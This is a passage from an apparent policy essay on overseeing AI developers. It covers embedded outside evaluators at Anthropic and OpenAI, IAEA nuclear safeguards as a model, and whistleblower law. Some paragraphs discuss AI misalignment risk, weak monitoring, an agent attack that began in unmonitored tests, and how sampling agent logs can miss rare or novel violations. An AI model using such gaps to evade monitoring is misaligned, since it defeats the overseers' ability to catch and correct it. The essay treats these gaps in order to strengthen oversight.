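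NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilots appeared much more restrictive than Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the programme did not meet the promise. He noted that OpenAI had presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies made a broader pledge to work with outside evaluators, and had not mentioned Altman's commitment.

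Mowshowitz's criticism looks fair as of December, since a few months of access under restricted terms is less than an employee has. The pilots may still expand. Apollo has the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will be able to judge how much its findings cover.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has separately reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks its models pose. For an earlier review, it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, read a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*).

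METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it agreed mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

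This kind of reassurance stops being valid as models improve. A reader who read only the headline conclusion of Anthropic's report would have missed that, and had no access to the examples that worried METR. The review appeared five days after Anthropic announced the embedded team, so it also shows that METR will criticise a company that hosts it. That willingness will be tested more severely if METR's criticism ever threatens a release.

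### Seven design choices

Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, examined seven questions that developers and evaluators need to settle before an assessment. Three days before their paper appeared, the AI Evaluator Forum, which promotes standards for such assessments, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter covers many of the same topics. Two of the paper's authors signed it, as did people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which would gain from more demand for evaluators.

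| Question | Charnock and colleagues | AI Evaluator Forum | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the controls on them, and model alignment | Models, serious incidents, and training, deployment and safety practices | The scope, as OpenAI did for the Hugging Face investigation |
| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, with access like that of senior internal staff | Access like that of highly privileged employees, except to customers' and other outsiders' data | Whether to grant a request for more access |
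| How long do they stay? | Continuously | No minimum | When the assessment ends |
| When do they investigate? | All the time, with special inquiries after serious incidents or changes | No timetable, but significant incidents should be included | Whether to admit evaluators at all, and when to tell them about an incident they have not seen |
| What terms protect them? | Editorial control, disclosure of conflicts and legal protection | The same, plus funding that would survive an unflattering report | Whom to admit, and whether to accept these terms |
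| What can they publish? | Detailed reports at least quarterly, with narrow redactions | Findings and evidence, after a time-limited redaction process | What to redact, within any agreed limits |
| Where can they take concerns? | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body | Directly to the board and other oversight bodies | How to respond |

Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence because developers change their models and monitoring so often that findings soon become outdated. A company that chooses when to invite evaluators may also wait until it expects a good result. Unannounced visits would make this harder, but they take a lot of work to arrange because evaluators need vetting, supervised devices and staff to interview. Evaluators who are already inside avoid most of that work. They may also grow close to the staff, as resident bank examiners did, so Charnock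 and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' coworkers outside the company review their findings.

The two groups differ most on access to the board. Under Charnock and colleagues' plan, a senior employee responsible for safety would receive findings first, although they acknowledge that this person might have reasons to downplay the findings. The Forum wants evaluators to have "prompt and unfiltered" contact with boards. The Forum's version is safer, and sending the employee the same report at the same time would have no drawback.

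Publication terms affect whether companies participate. Charnock and colleagues consider an exit clause, which would let a developer block a report as long as the public learned that the assessment had taken place. This might attract reluctant companies, but the developer could suppress the findings that outsiders most need. The researchers recommend guaranteeing publication instead.

Under a voluntary system, companies that admit evaluators also take on legal and reputational risks that companies that refuse can avoid. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. If evaluators' reports can end up as evidence in lawsuits, a cautious lawyer may advise a company against inviting evaluators. Making assessments compulsory for every frontier developer would remove this disadvantage. The SAFE AI Act, a draft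 bill in Congress, would go further and place government evaluators inside the companies.

### Ties between the evaluators and the companies

METR has received the most criticism over its independence. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and METR has said it takes no funding from frontier developers.

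The reply about timing answers the charge for the summer investigation but not for METR's newer work at OpenAI, which began after Christiano's appointment. Keeping that investigator off OpenAI assignments would largely solve the problem and would not imply that the investigator had done anything wrong.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw. SE Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

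AI companies and safety officials answer that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. That supports allowing former employees to be evaluators, but it is a weak reason to let them assess close friends or recent colleagues. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, as financial audit rules do. A small field may need these rules more than a large one, since an evaluator's next employer could easily be a company under review.

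Critics also object to some METR staff's ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned with AI risk. These ties would be more likely to make an evaluator too alarmed than too lenient. Including evaluators who disagree about how dangerous AI is, as the Forum recommends, would help counter this bias but would not reduce the companies' influence over who gets invited.

METR is stricter about money than about personal ties. It took no payment for the OpenAI investigation but accepted free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the evidence. This access wasn't income, but OpenAI could have slowed the investigation by withholding it.

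Accenture is less independent. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture, though it acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI.

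The Forum's letter, published the same day as the Accenture announcement, asks companies to avoid evaluators with whom they do other significant business. It forbids payment that depends on the findings, but not all payment. Gujarat's auditors show why that may not be enough, since their fees did not formally depend on their findings either. Paying evaluators from a shared fund, and having someone other than the developer choose them, would address both problems.

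### Who hears a serious concern

If management dislikes an evaluator's finding, the evaluator needs to be able to report it to someone who can overrule management. Charnock and colleagues suggest Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee as possible recipients.

The trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. This gives the board some protection from investors who want a faster release. But the trust can respond less directly to an evaluator's warning, because it chooses directors rather than deciding whether to release a model. The threat of replacement might make directors listen, but Madison expected officials to leave such drastic powers unused on ordinary occasions. How well the trust can resist pressure also depends on who can amend its powers, and how easily.

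OpenAI's committee has more direct power because the company's safety framework lets it reverse management's decisions. But the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance, so an evaluator who reports to it has not gone outside the organisation. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators eventually to be able to take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body. They do not specify how serious a concern must be, and it would be better for the parties to agree on this before a dispute arises over a particular model.

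### The six questions

| Question | Anthropic's embedded evaluators | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and can dismiss the watcher? | Anthropic chooses the evaluators. It has promised permanent access, but no law stops it from ending an arrangement | OpenAI chose the four organisations. Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks |
| Who pays? | METR takes no money from developers. Anthropic pays Accenture | METR takes no money from developers, but has accepted free use of OpenAI's models |
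| What can the watcher see without permission? | Whatever its employee-like access covers | Material within the agreed scope |
| Who can start an inquiry? | The evaluators, within their access. The public has no right to demand one | The evaluators, within the agreed scope. The public has no right to demand one |
| What must follow a finding? | METR publishes its risk assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. No law makes Anthropic adopt its recommendations | OpenAI gets time to fix problems before publication. No law makes it adopt the recommendations |
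| Who checks the watcher? | Nobody officially, though another evaluator could repeat some of the work | Nobody officially, though the four organisations could check one another |

METR now works inside both companies, so it can compare their safeguards in a way that neither company's staff can. But if METR overlooks a danger at one, it may overlook the same danger at the other. Asking a second organisation to repeat part of METR's work would help, provided both companies agreed to share the evidence they gave METR.

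Apollo Research, which does this work itself, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. Contracts could help before any law does by letting evaluators list the requests a developer refused. A developer could still end an assessment early, but the contract could require it to publish its reasons alongside a statement from the evaluators.

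These terms would help less against a developer that hid a model or a computing cluster, because evaluators cannot request records of something they do not know exists. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem when governments concealed whole facilities.

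## Nuclear safeguards and the inspection of states that may be cheating

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material to check that none of it goes into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers must accept these inspections, known as safeguards. They are the fullest working example of inspection designed for parties that may be deceiving the inspectors. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) lists ways a state might deceive them, including false records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another plant during an inspection. The same basic rules apply to Canada and Iran, so a routine inspection does not imply that a state is suspected of cheating.

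### From the declaration to the cotton cloth

A state first declares its nuclear material and the design of each facility that handles it, and inspectors confirm that the building matches the description. The operator then keeps accounts of the material. Opening stock plus arrivals, minus departures, should equal closing stock, and any gap is called "material unaccounted for". In a plant that handles powders and liquids, the gap is rarely zero because every measurement has error. The agency therefore tests whether the gap is larger than measurement error could explain.

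Inspectors compare a plant's accounts with the state's reports, count the items and measure some of them. They can detect an empty container by tipping it to feel its weight, but detecting one that is missing a few per cent of its material takes careful weighing and laboratory analysis. The agency normally gives at least 24 hours' notice for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and at least a week for others, though it can make some routine visits unannounced. It can also inspect two plants at once, so that the state cannot present the same material at both.

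Seals and cameras monitor nuclear material between inspectors' visits. A seal won't stop anyone from opening a container, but it shows whether somebody did. An intact seal saves inspectors from measuring the contents again, while a broken one means they have to remeasure, though it doesn't prove theft. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI, cites this monitoring as a precedent.

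Inspectors take environmental samples to detect nuclear work that a state has not declared. They wipe surfaces with very clean cotton cloth, and laboratories search the cloth for traces of nuclear material. If they found highly enriched uranium in a plant that declared only low enrichment, the state would need to explain it. Inspectors can also wipe their own hands and clothes before going in, which makes it harder for the state to blame a suspicious result on them.

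### How much, and how soon

Inspectors cannot look for every missing gram, so the agency plans around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that a nuclear explosive could be made. This is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, it is an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides critical of the agency, calls these figures too high. If a skilled state can build a bomb with less, inspectors could meet their targets and still miss enough material for one.

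Timely detection means discovering a diversion before the state could turn the material into weapon parts. The agency estimates that this conversion would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for their pure compounds, one to three months for used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. To be cautious, it assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. Even so, inspectors normally check highly enriched uranium only once a month, which could be too late.

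### How many items to check

Suppose a store holds N containers and a state has secretly emptied d of them. Inspectors pick n containers at random. Each emptied container has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, and so a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping. If these chances were independent, all d would escape with probability (1 − n/N)^d. Let P be the chance the inspectors want of catching at least one. Then

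(1 − n/N)^d = 1 − P,

which gives

n = N(1 − (1 − P)^(1/d)).

Inspectors round the formula's result up. With 100 containers and P = 0.9, they need 21 checks if the state has emptied ten containers, but 90 if it has emptied one. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the formula is an approximation. It tends to overestimate the number of checks slightly, and the exact answer in the first case is 20.

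Inspectors don't know how many containers a cheating state has emptied, but they can calculate the fewest it would have to empty to get a "significant quantity", which is 8 kg for plutonium. In an example from a 1982 IAEA manual, a store holds 360 containers with 0.375 kg of plutonium in each. The state would have to empty at least 22 of them, and inspectors who check 48 containers have a 95% chance of finding an empty one. If each container held 8 kg, the state would need to empty only one, and inspectors would have to check 342 for the same chance of finding it.

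The manual assumes that a state stealing nuclear material will adapt to the inspection plan. The state could split the theft among several stores, which makes it harder to detect at any one of them. But it would then have to avoid detection at every store, and the manual shows that the overall risk of missing the theft stays about the same. The state could also take a little from each of many containers. A quick test would miss such small losses, but more containers would be short, so inspectors measure a smaller sample much more precisely.

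### A million agent sessions

The same formula shows how much sampling would help at an AI developer. Suppose a company keeps logs of one million sessions in which its AI agents worked on internal tasks, and reviewers want a 90% chance of finding at least one serious violation. If 1,000 sessions contain serious violations, reviewers need to check about 2,300. If only 10 do, they need to check about 206,000. Sampling therefore takes far more work when misbehaviour is rare. Nuclear inspectors can rule out a bomb made from one stolen container when no container holds enough material, but a single agent session might do serious harm.

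The formula also assumes that the inventory is complete. A session that nobody logged cannot be selected, however large the sample. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, began in tests that OpenAI's monitoring did not cover.

Finally, the reviewer has to recognise a violation when checking a session that contains one. If the reviewer spots a bad session only half the time, the number of checks needed doubles, to about 4,600 or 411,000. If the reviewer spots one in five and there are 10 bad sessions, reading all one million sessions gives only an 89% chance of spotting any. Even that figure is optimistic because it assumes the reviewer's mistakes are independent. If all ten sessions involve the same unfamiliar trick, the reviewer may well miss every one.

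A developer would do better to screen every session automatically and have people read the ones that are flagged. Outside reviewers could then check a random sample of the unflagged sessions to test the screening, much as Gujarat's backchecks tested the auditors.

### Iraq, North Korea and the search for undeclared work

Until the early 1990s, safeguards concentrated on material that states had declared. Iraq had accepted inspections, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019) notes that Iraq had enriched uranium with electromagnetic machines, a method the United States used for its wartime bomb project. More careful counting at the declared sites would not have found those machines. The agency's accounts also start only after uranium leaves the mine and mill, so a secret plant could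 run on uranium that never appeared in them.

In May 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium. IAEA inspectors found that the plutonium did not match the waste from separating it, which suggested that the country had made more than it admitted. American satellite images also showed two camouflaged buildings of the kind used to store nuclear waste. North Korea said that the buildings were military and that the agency had fabricated the inconsistencies.

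According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), the agency's director general demanded a special inspection of North Korea in February 1993, one that would go beyond the routine visits and places. North Korea refused. On 1 April the agency's board found North Korea in breach and referred the case to the UN Security Council, which called on the country to comply. In May 1994 North Korea hurriedly unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed the evidence of how much plutonium it might have made.

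Under a deal with the United States that October, inspectors stayed to monitor a freeze on the main facilities, but 17 rounds of technical talks made no progress on the central questions about the original declaration. In December 2002 North Korea cut the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Inspectors had missed Iraq's programme, but they caught North Korea's false declaration within about a year. In Becker's terms, the chance of detection was high, but the penalties that followed were too weak to outweigh what North Korea expected to gain.

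The agency responded to these cases by trying to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. The Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997, requires states to report more of their nuclear activities, including uranium mines, and gives inspectors access to more places. It also lets them take environmental samples at locations they specify. But states have to agree to it separately. According to an IAEA brochure, 136 had brought it into force, just over two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements.

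The protocol also lets the agency inspect some declared facilities less once it concludes that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. Nuclear Policy 101 gives the example of ordinary power reactors, where routine inspections fall from four a year to one. This rewards openness and frees inspectors for harder cases, but it carries the risk seen at Davis-Besse, where the American regulator looked less closely because it thought well of the owner.

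### Iran after the bombing

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined in. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that as of November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

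Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. The only facility they have visited since the strikes began is the Bushehr power station, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). They have therefore been unable to verify 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had measured the stockpile before the war, so other governments at least know how much uranium is unverified.

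Iran told the agency that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities again. Its ambassador argued that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). In October the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, had already said that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). At the board's November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026).

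Iran's fear is reasonable in one respect, since an attacker could use a report of the uranium's location to choose a target. But whoever is to blame, nobody outside Iran can confirm where the uranium is. Inspectors of AI developers would face a milder form of the same problem. Their notes on where a company keeps its most capable model and how it protects the model would be useful to a thief or a hostile government. A company could use that risk as an excuse to keep inspectors out, so an inspectorate would need security at least as good as the company's.

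### Consent, money and votes

Even a state that has signed a safeguards agreement can limit how it is inspected. It can reject individual inspectors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency generally needs its consent to inspect beyond the usual places. Stronger rights on paper may not help much. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand "challenge inspections" of one another, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that nobody has ever carried one out. James Madison similarly expected that an absolute veto would go largely unused.

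The five recognised nuclear powers have far lighter obligations than other states. Each offers a list of facilities, and the agency chooses which of them to inspect. Most frontier AI developers are based in two of the five, the United States and China. Both governments are used to deciding which of their sites foreigners may see, and would probably want the same freedom over data centres.

The agency has said that its funding has not kept up with demand. According to Nuclear Policy 101, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium under safeguards grew from 20 tonnes in 1984 to 420 tonnes in 2019, while the verification budget rose from about $70 million to $160 million, not adjusted for inflation. Tonnage exaggerates the extra work, because a large sealed store takes little more effort to inspect than a small one. But the number of facilities holding such material has also roughly tripled,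 to more than 900.

The response to a finding then depends on politics. The board consists of 35 countries with their own alliances and quarrels. It can refer a breach to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, all nuclear powers, can veto action. One of the governments pressing Iran in November had bombed the sites it wanted inspected. The bombing makes it easier for Iran to present the inspectors as working for its enemies, though it does not weaken the legal case for access.

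The IAEA reports every year that most states' declared material remains in peaceful use. This could mean that the risk of detection deters cheating, or that few of these states wanted a bomb. The agency concedes that deterrence is essentially impossible to quantify.

### What an inspector could count at an AI developer

Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI to nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that both are expensive and countable, have civilian and military uses, and come from a small number of suppliers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets out three tasks for inspectors: finding the computers, checking that known computers are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that test results are genuine.

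Inspectors could even apply a kind of material balance to computing time. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours available in a year, and the hours declared for training runs, customer services and idle time should add up to that total. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Illinois law, would take about 69 million chip-hours, or 8% of the total. An 8% error in the accounts could therefore hide the whole run.

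Inspectors would also have to tell training from ordinary use. The draft treaty on superintelligence suggests restricting how fast chips can exchange data, because large training runs need much faster connections between chips. A developer might then split a run among several cloud companies so that none sees enough to report it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to splitting bank transfers to stay below a reporting limit. Inspectors would therefore need to combine records from all the providers.

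*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using satellite images and monitoring energy use to detect undeclared data centres. These methods should work best for very large sites, which are hard to hide. They would reveal little about a small project inside a data centre that also serves ordinary customers.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection to inspecting AI developers than they first appear. Some uranium enrichment plants already admit inspectors to their centrifuge halls at short notice, under rules that limit what the inspectors do there and protect sensitive designs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest computing clusters, in ways that protect trade secrets.

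Model weights cannot be accounted for the way plutonium can. A theft of 8 kg of plutonium leaves the store 8 kg short, but someone can copy a model's weights without changing the inventory. The copy could be running elsewhere within hours, so safeguards would often have to prevent copying rather than detect it in time. AI also has no equivalent of a significant quantity. A threshold such as 10²⁶ operations measures how much computing a developer used, and developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less. Counting chips cannot establish whether a model is dangerous, because that depends on what the model can do and who has it.

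Counting is still worth doing, because other inspectors could check what they find against a complete list of chips, training runs and logs. An evaluator working inside a company could ask about a training run that appears in the power and computing records but not in the list of models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that mismatches like this one, missed reports and credible complaints from outsiders should trigger closer scrutiny. If the rules set these triggers in advance, inspectors could start without a political vote.

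### The six questions

| Question | IAEA safeguards in a state without recognised nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Who appoints and can dismiss the watcher? | The director general appoints inspectors with the board's approval. A state can refuse individual inspectors but cannot choose a different agency |
| Who pays? | The agency's member states, through its budget |
| What can the watcher see without permission? | Agreed points at declared sites, and the accounts. The Additional Protocol adds more places. In practice the state can still shut the door |
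| Who can start an inquiry? | The agency. Other governments can pass it intelligence |
| What must follow a finding? | Nothing automatic. The board can refer a breach to the Security Council |
| Who checks the watcher? | The board. States also measure their own material and can dispute the agency's figures |

The agency is very good at measuring what a state shows it, but it often needs help to learn where else to look. In North Korea, that help came from satellites. The United States recently offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran complained about the offer in a letter to the agency. An AI company's own employees are the people most likely to know about an undeclared model or training run.

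## Whistleblowers and the detection of wrongdoing from inside a firm

An inspector has to go looking for wrongdoing that employees may come across in their ordinary work. The best comparison of who exposes it is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, by the finance economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009). They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the United States between 1996 and 2004, kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed weak cases, such as suits that a judge dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. That left 216 cases, and they read about 800 news items on each to work out who had first exposed the alleged fraud. Nearly all the companies settled without admitting anything, so the frauds remain allegations.

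### Who finds fraud, and how much nobody finds

In 152 of the cases, someone other than the company's own management or board exposed the fraud. Employees exposed 17% of these frauds, short sellers (who profit when a share price falls) 14.5%, the media 13%, industry regulators (such as those for energy or medicines) 13%, auditors about 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7%. These figures come from the October 2009 manuscript of an article published in 2010. Dyck and colleagues' 2007 working paper gave 19% for employees, 16% for industry regulators, 14% each for the media and auditors, and 6% for the SEC. In both versions, no single group exposed more than a fifth of the frauds.

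The employees' share is probably too low. If an employee secretly tipped off a reporter, the economists would have credited the reporter. They also credited only whoever first set off a scandal, which for Enron was the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the Enron whistleblower. When they gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%.

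As in Gujarat, auditors had reason to keep quiet because they risked losing the client. Half of those who exposed a client's fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with around 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way.

Studies of detected fraud can mislead because they omit frauds that everyone keeps quiet about. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. About a fifth of large public companies had used Andersen, and after 2001 new auditors, journalists and short sellers had reason to search those companies' accounts. Suppose old frauds surfaced at 3 in every 100 former Andersen clients but only 1 in 100 other companies. If both groups had cheated equally often, ordinary scrutiny was catching at most a third of the frauds.

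"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" estimates that a third of corporate frauds are normally detected, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. It also estimates that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in any year. The detection estimate is based on the extra scrutiny that Arthur Andersen's former clients received after the auditor collapsed. It assumes that these clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, which earlier research supports. Even the extra scrutiny must have missed some frauds, so the true detection rate may be lower.

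Together, the two studies imply that employees were the first to expose at most about 6% of frauds at large companies. Yet Dyck and colleagues think few frauds can happen without several employees knowing. Most people who know about a fraud therefore seem to say nothing, or at least nothing that reaches the public.

### What speaking up costs

The 2009 manuscript describes 27 employees who exposed a fraud. By its detailed count, 37% hid their identity, though its introduction gives the figure as 45%. Of the 17 whose names became public, 14 (82%) alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them into leaving or significantly changed their duties. The lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed the accounting at Xerox, said Bingham would "never get a job in Corporate America again".

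These are the employees' own allegations, and some may have spoken out in revenge for a dismissal they deserved. But people who expected the worst treatment probably never came forward, so the sample may also understate the risk.

After Enron, Congress gave employees of public companies legal protection against retaliation. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that this protection led more employees to expose frauds, although the period they could study was short. Over the same years, auditors' share of detections rose from 6% to 24% after new standards gave them more responsibility for finding fraud.

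Financial rewards seem to have worked better. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and whistleblowers can often claim a reward, employees exposed 41% of frauds, against 14% in other industries. The gap remained after adjusting for regulation and the typical number of management layers in an industry, but it rests on fewer than 30 employee cases in total.

### Two ways of paying for information

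The rewards in health care come from the False Claims Act. Someone who knows that a company has cheated the federal government can sue on the government's behalf, in a qui tam suit. The Justice Department can take over the case, but if it declines, the whistleblower can usually continue alone. A successful whistleblower gets 15 to 30% of the money recovered. Of the three settled suits in the study, two paid $35 million and one paid $70 million, though such cases took 5 to 10 years.

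The SEC's programme gives the whistleblower less control. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency pays 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects when original information leads to sanctions above $1 million. The whistleblower gets no reward if the SEC doesn't pursue the case.

The two schemes have recently moved in opposite directions. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports that whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 qui tam suits that year, and that settlements and judgments under the Act reached a record $6.8 billion. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Received Record $6.8 Billion From False Claims Act in 2025* (2026) attributes more than $5.3 billion of that to whistleblowers' suits. But The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes judgments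 under appeal, one of them for $1.6 billion.

SEC whistleblower awards fell from $255 million in fiscal 2024 to about $60 million, shared among 48 people, in a year when the agency lost 17% of its staff, according to the law firm Outten & Golden (2026). The agency then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 (Whistleblower Network News, *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*). By August total payouts had recovered slightly, but the average award was the smallest ever, according to Wang (2026, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*). Awards vary a lot from year to year because a few large cases dominate them. Still, a government that loses interest in enforcement can shrink the SEC's programme without repealing any law, and would find it harder to stop people from filing their own suits.

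The usual objection to rewards is that they attract baseless claims. Dyck and colleagues found that a smaller proportion of shareholder suits were frivolous in health care than elsewhere, and concluded that the government should extend rewards to corporate fraud in general. Their evidence is indirect because they didn't count baseless qui tam complaints.

Neither scheme fits AI safety well. An employee could use the False Claims Act if a developer lied about its tests to win a government contract, or go to the SEC if it misled investors. In other cases, there may be no fine or settlement from which to pay a reward. Where a safety law does impose fines, the reward could still be small. In Illinois, 30% of the highest penalty for a first violation would be $300,000. A reward for AI employees would have to be a fixed sum, perhaps paid from a levy on developers after an investigator confirmed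 the report.

### OpenAI's leavers and the laws that followed

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. The refusal put at risk nearly $2 million in shares that Kokotajlo had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

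California has since protected whistleblowers through SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and also requires developers to publish safety frameworks. The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened an encrypted channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. An important U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, has not become law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with support from both parties, but LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, lists no action since it went to committee in May 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

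| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Office channel | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it? | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | People who know of a breach through their work with a model provider | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What can they report? | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" |
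| To whom? | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate | The AI Office, anonymously if they wish | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a manager or a colleague with power to act |
| What is the remedy for retaliation? | A lawsuit, with legal fees for a successful employee, and possibly an early injunction | National laws under the EU's whistleblower directive, which was due to cover AI Act breaches from August 2026 | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages. No contract can waive these rights |

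SB 53 covers few people. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. An accountant who noticed payments for a computing cluster missing from the company's records would probably fall outside SB 53, though California's general whistleblower statute would protect a report of something illegal.

The federal bill is broader, but it was not written with embedded evaluators in mind. It protects employees who raise a concern with someone "working for the employer", which would not obviously include an embedded METR evaluator. It would not clearly protect the evaluator either, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, and METR takes no money from developers. A simple fix would be to add independent evaluators both to the people who can receive protected reports and to the people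 the bill protects.

Proving retaliation is difficult under any law. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, as they could not in Carmen Segarra's dispute with the New York Fed. The federal bill would help by using the same burden of proof as the law that protects aviation whistleblowers. The employee would have to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer would then have to produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

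### A danger that breaks no law

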